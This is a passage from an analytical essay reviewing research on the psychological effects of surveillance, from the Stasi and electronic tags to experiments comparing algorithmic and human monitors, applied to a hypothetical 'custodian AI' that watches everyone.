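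Comparisons over time also reflect other changes. The Boston Marathon bombing happened two months before the disclosures, so interest in terrorism might have fallen that summer anyway. This is less of a problem for Marthews and Tucker, because they compared many kinds of search term in many countries.

People shied away from the subjects they thought might get them into trouble. Under a custodian AI, that subject would be advanced computing, so the meteorologist might stop reading about AI chips.

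In East Germany, the Stasi interfered with people as well as watching them. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch estimated its long-term effects by comparing counties on either side of regional borders. The Stasi's regional offices recruited informants at different rates, so neighbouring counties could be similar in most ways but have different numbers of informants. After reunification, people in the more heavily spied-on counties trusted each other and institutions less, had lower incomes and were more exposed to unemployment.

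The effects outlasted the Stasi, so people may not recover as soon as observation stops. But the Stasi imprisoned people and ruined careers, and its informants were often neighbours and colleagues, so distrust was a sensible response. The meteorologist would have no such reason to suspect her friends, because the monitor wouldn't need informants. The East German comparison doesn't separate the harm of being observed from the harm of what the Stasi did next.

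Electronic tags present the same problem. Someone who wears one is monitored day and night, often for months. But the tag also enforces a curfew, other people may see it, and a flat battery can look like an attempt to escape. A wearer who sleeps badly may be reacting to the tracking or to the prospect of prison, and it is hard to tell which from an interview.

### Human and machine observers

Most people in these studies had a human observer or could assume that a human would eventually look. The custodian's monitor would be a machine, and two sets of experiments appear to conflict on whether people would find a machine easier to accept.

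Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, told 117 students that an app would track them during a test and give them feedback. The students could choose whether an algorithm or a person at the company analysed the data, and about 79% chose the algorithm. In a second experiment, 215 business students considered two job offers that differed only in whether an algorithm or a person analysed data from a badge that tracked their social interactions. They were more willing to take the job with the algorithm, mainly because they expected less negative judgement and therefore felt freer.

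Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, found the opposite. Students in online meetings thought up ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed", which was just an account the researchers had created, supposedly monitored them. After three minutes, the observer told each group that it wasn't producing enough ideas. In the better controlled of two such experiments, the 60 students who thought an AI was monitoring them felt less autonomy and went on to produce fewer ideas than the 57 who thought a human was. Seven of the 60 criticised the surveillance afterwards, compared with none of the 57.

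| Experiment | Measure | Machine observer | Human observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raveendhran and Fast, test-taking app | Share who chose it | 79% | 21% |
| Raveendhran and Fast, job offers | Willingness to accept, from 1 to 7 | 3.54 | 2.66 |
| Schlund and Zitek, theme park | Felt autonomy, from 1 to 7 | 3.91 | 4.61 |
| Schlund and Zitek, theme park | Ideas per person | 6.18 | 7.74 |

Schlund and Zitek think the purpose of the monitoring explains the conflict. They asked 814 people to imagine working in a call centre that analysed their calls. When the company used the analysis to evaluate them, people felt less autonomy under an algorithm than under a human. When the company used it only to help them improve, the difference disappeared. Raveendhran and Fast offered helpful feedback in their first experiment, so it fits this explanation.

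But purpose can't be the whole explanation. Raveendhran and Fast also varied the purpose of the tracking in an experiment with 1,101 employed adults. Participants were more willing to accept tracking by an algorithm than by other people, even when the company would use the data to make personnel decisions.

Both results make more sense if people have two worries about being watched. One is that the observer will think badly of them, and a machine seems less likely to have an opinion. The other is that the observer will misunderstand them and act on the mistake, and many people think machines are bad at understanding context. Someone choosing an app in advance may think mostly about embarrassment, while someone who has just been reprimanded by a machine while trying hard has reason to think about mistakes. Schlund and Zitek quote a student who tried to become "like a mannequin" during exams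 because she feared the monitoring software would misread her movements.

A superhumanly precise monitor should reduce the fear of mistakes once people believe it is precise, but it might bring back the fear of judgement. Raveendhran and Fast suggest that people may object to humanlike technology when it could judge them. If the monitor understood why the meteorologist was crying in the bath, she would find it hard to think of it as a mindless instrument. She could feel much as she would under a human observer, though less worried about being wrongly accused.

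The machine's advantage was also small compared with the advantage of having no observer. Raveendhran and Fast asked 1,063 people to imagine working for a company with one of several monitoring systems or none. Of those who imagined no monitoring, 82.4% liked the situation, compared with 47.4% of those who imagined an algorithm monitoring them and about 41% of those who imagined a human. Replacing the human with an algorithm therefore raised approval by about six percentage points, while removing monitoring raised it by about 41.

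Most of these experiments either had people imagine a job or lasted less than an hour, and Raveendhran and Fast acknowledge that people might stop paying attention to who was tracking them over time. Schlund and Zitek also ran their experiments before ChatGPT's public release. People who have since talked to a chatbot that understands their jokes may be less afraid that a machine will take them literally.

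There is little newer evidence on this. Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers’ compliance*, argue that people's responses to algorithmic surveillance depend heavily on whether it takes their behaviour out of context. That fits the idea that people fear being misread. They surveyed 435 European online workers in three waves, which is more realistic than using an imaginary job. But the systems might affect these workers' work, so the survey can't isolate the effect of observation either.

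### What a lifetime might change

The small correlations from the workplace are an uncertain guide to how much harmless observation would hurt the meteorologist. They are too high in one respect, because employees also worry about their jobs. They are too low in another, because the monitoring was narrower. Employees go home at the end of the day, and the Finnish participants could go to a café, but the custodian's monitor would follow people everywhere and would be meant to detect their intentions as well as their typing speed. Nobody knows which error is larger, so the correlations can't be taken as an upper limit on the harm.

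The average effect could also be small even if a minority were severely harmed. One of the ten Finnish households found the surveillance unbearable. Ten households are far too few to establish a rate, but if the same share of the world's eight billion people felt that way, 800 million people would find the surveillance unbearable and have nowhere to go to escape it.

The fact that most people adapt also doesn't settle whether observation harms them. Someone might stop minding a camera because she has learned that it does nothing to her, or because she has given up whatever she didn't want seen and no longer thinks about it. In either case, she would report less concern on a questionnaire. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know what she did before the camera was installed and whether she took it up again. The Finnish study recorded some of the activities that people dropped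 or moved elsewhere, but it lasted only a year.

The meteorologist might live under the monitor for 40 years, and her grandchildren would never have known anything else. Reiman feared that such people would grow up unable to criticise convention. No experiment has followed children into adulthood under constant but harmless observation, so his prediction remains untested. Surveillance in East Germany left lasting distrust, but it relied on informants and led to arrests, so harmless observation might not have the same effect.

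Secret observation is even harder to study. Researchers normally need people's consent before putting cameras in their homes, and people who consent know about the cameras. The evidence therefore applies to a monitor that people know about or suspect, and can't help decide whether the custodian would harm someone who never suspected it was reading her letters.

Researchers could get closer to the announced version than they have so far. They could randomly assign several hundred households to a year of no monitoring, monitoring by software that seals every recording, or monitoring that lets a stranger watch. A difference between the first two groups would be better evidence of the effect of observation itself than anything available now. But participants would still know that the experiment would end and that they could leave early.

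Existing studies don't cover people who spend their whole lives under an observer they know will never punish ordinary conduct. A researcher can promise this for a year, and participants may believe it. A custodian could make the same promise to everyone, but at first people would have no record to judge it by. Those who doubted the promise would live with the fear of punishment as well as the monitor, possibly for decades, even if the custodian kept its word.
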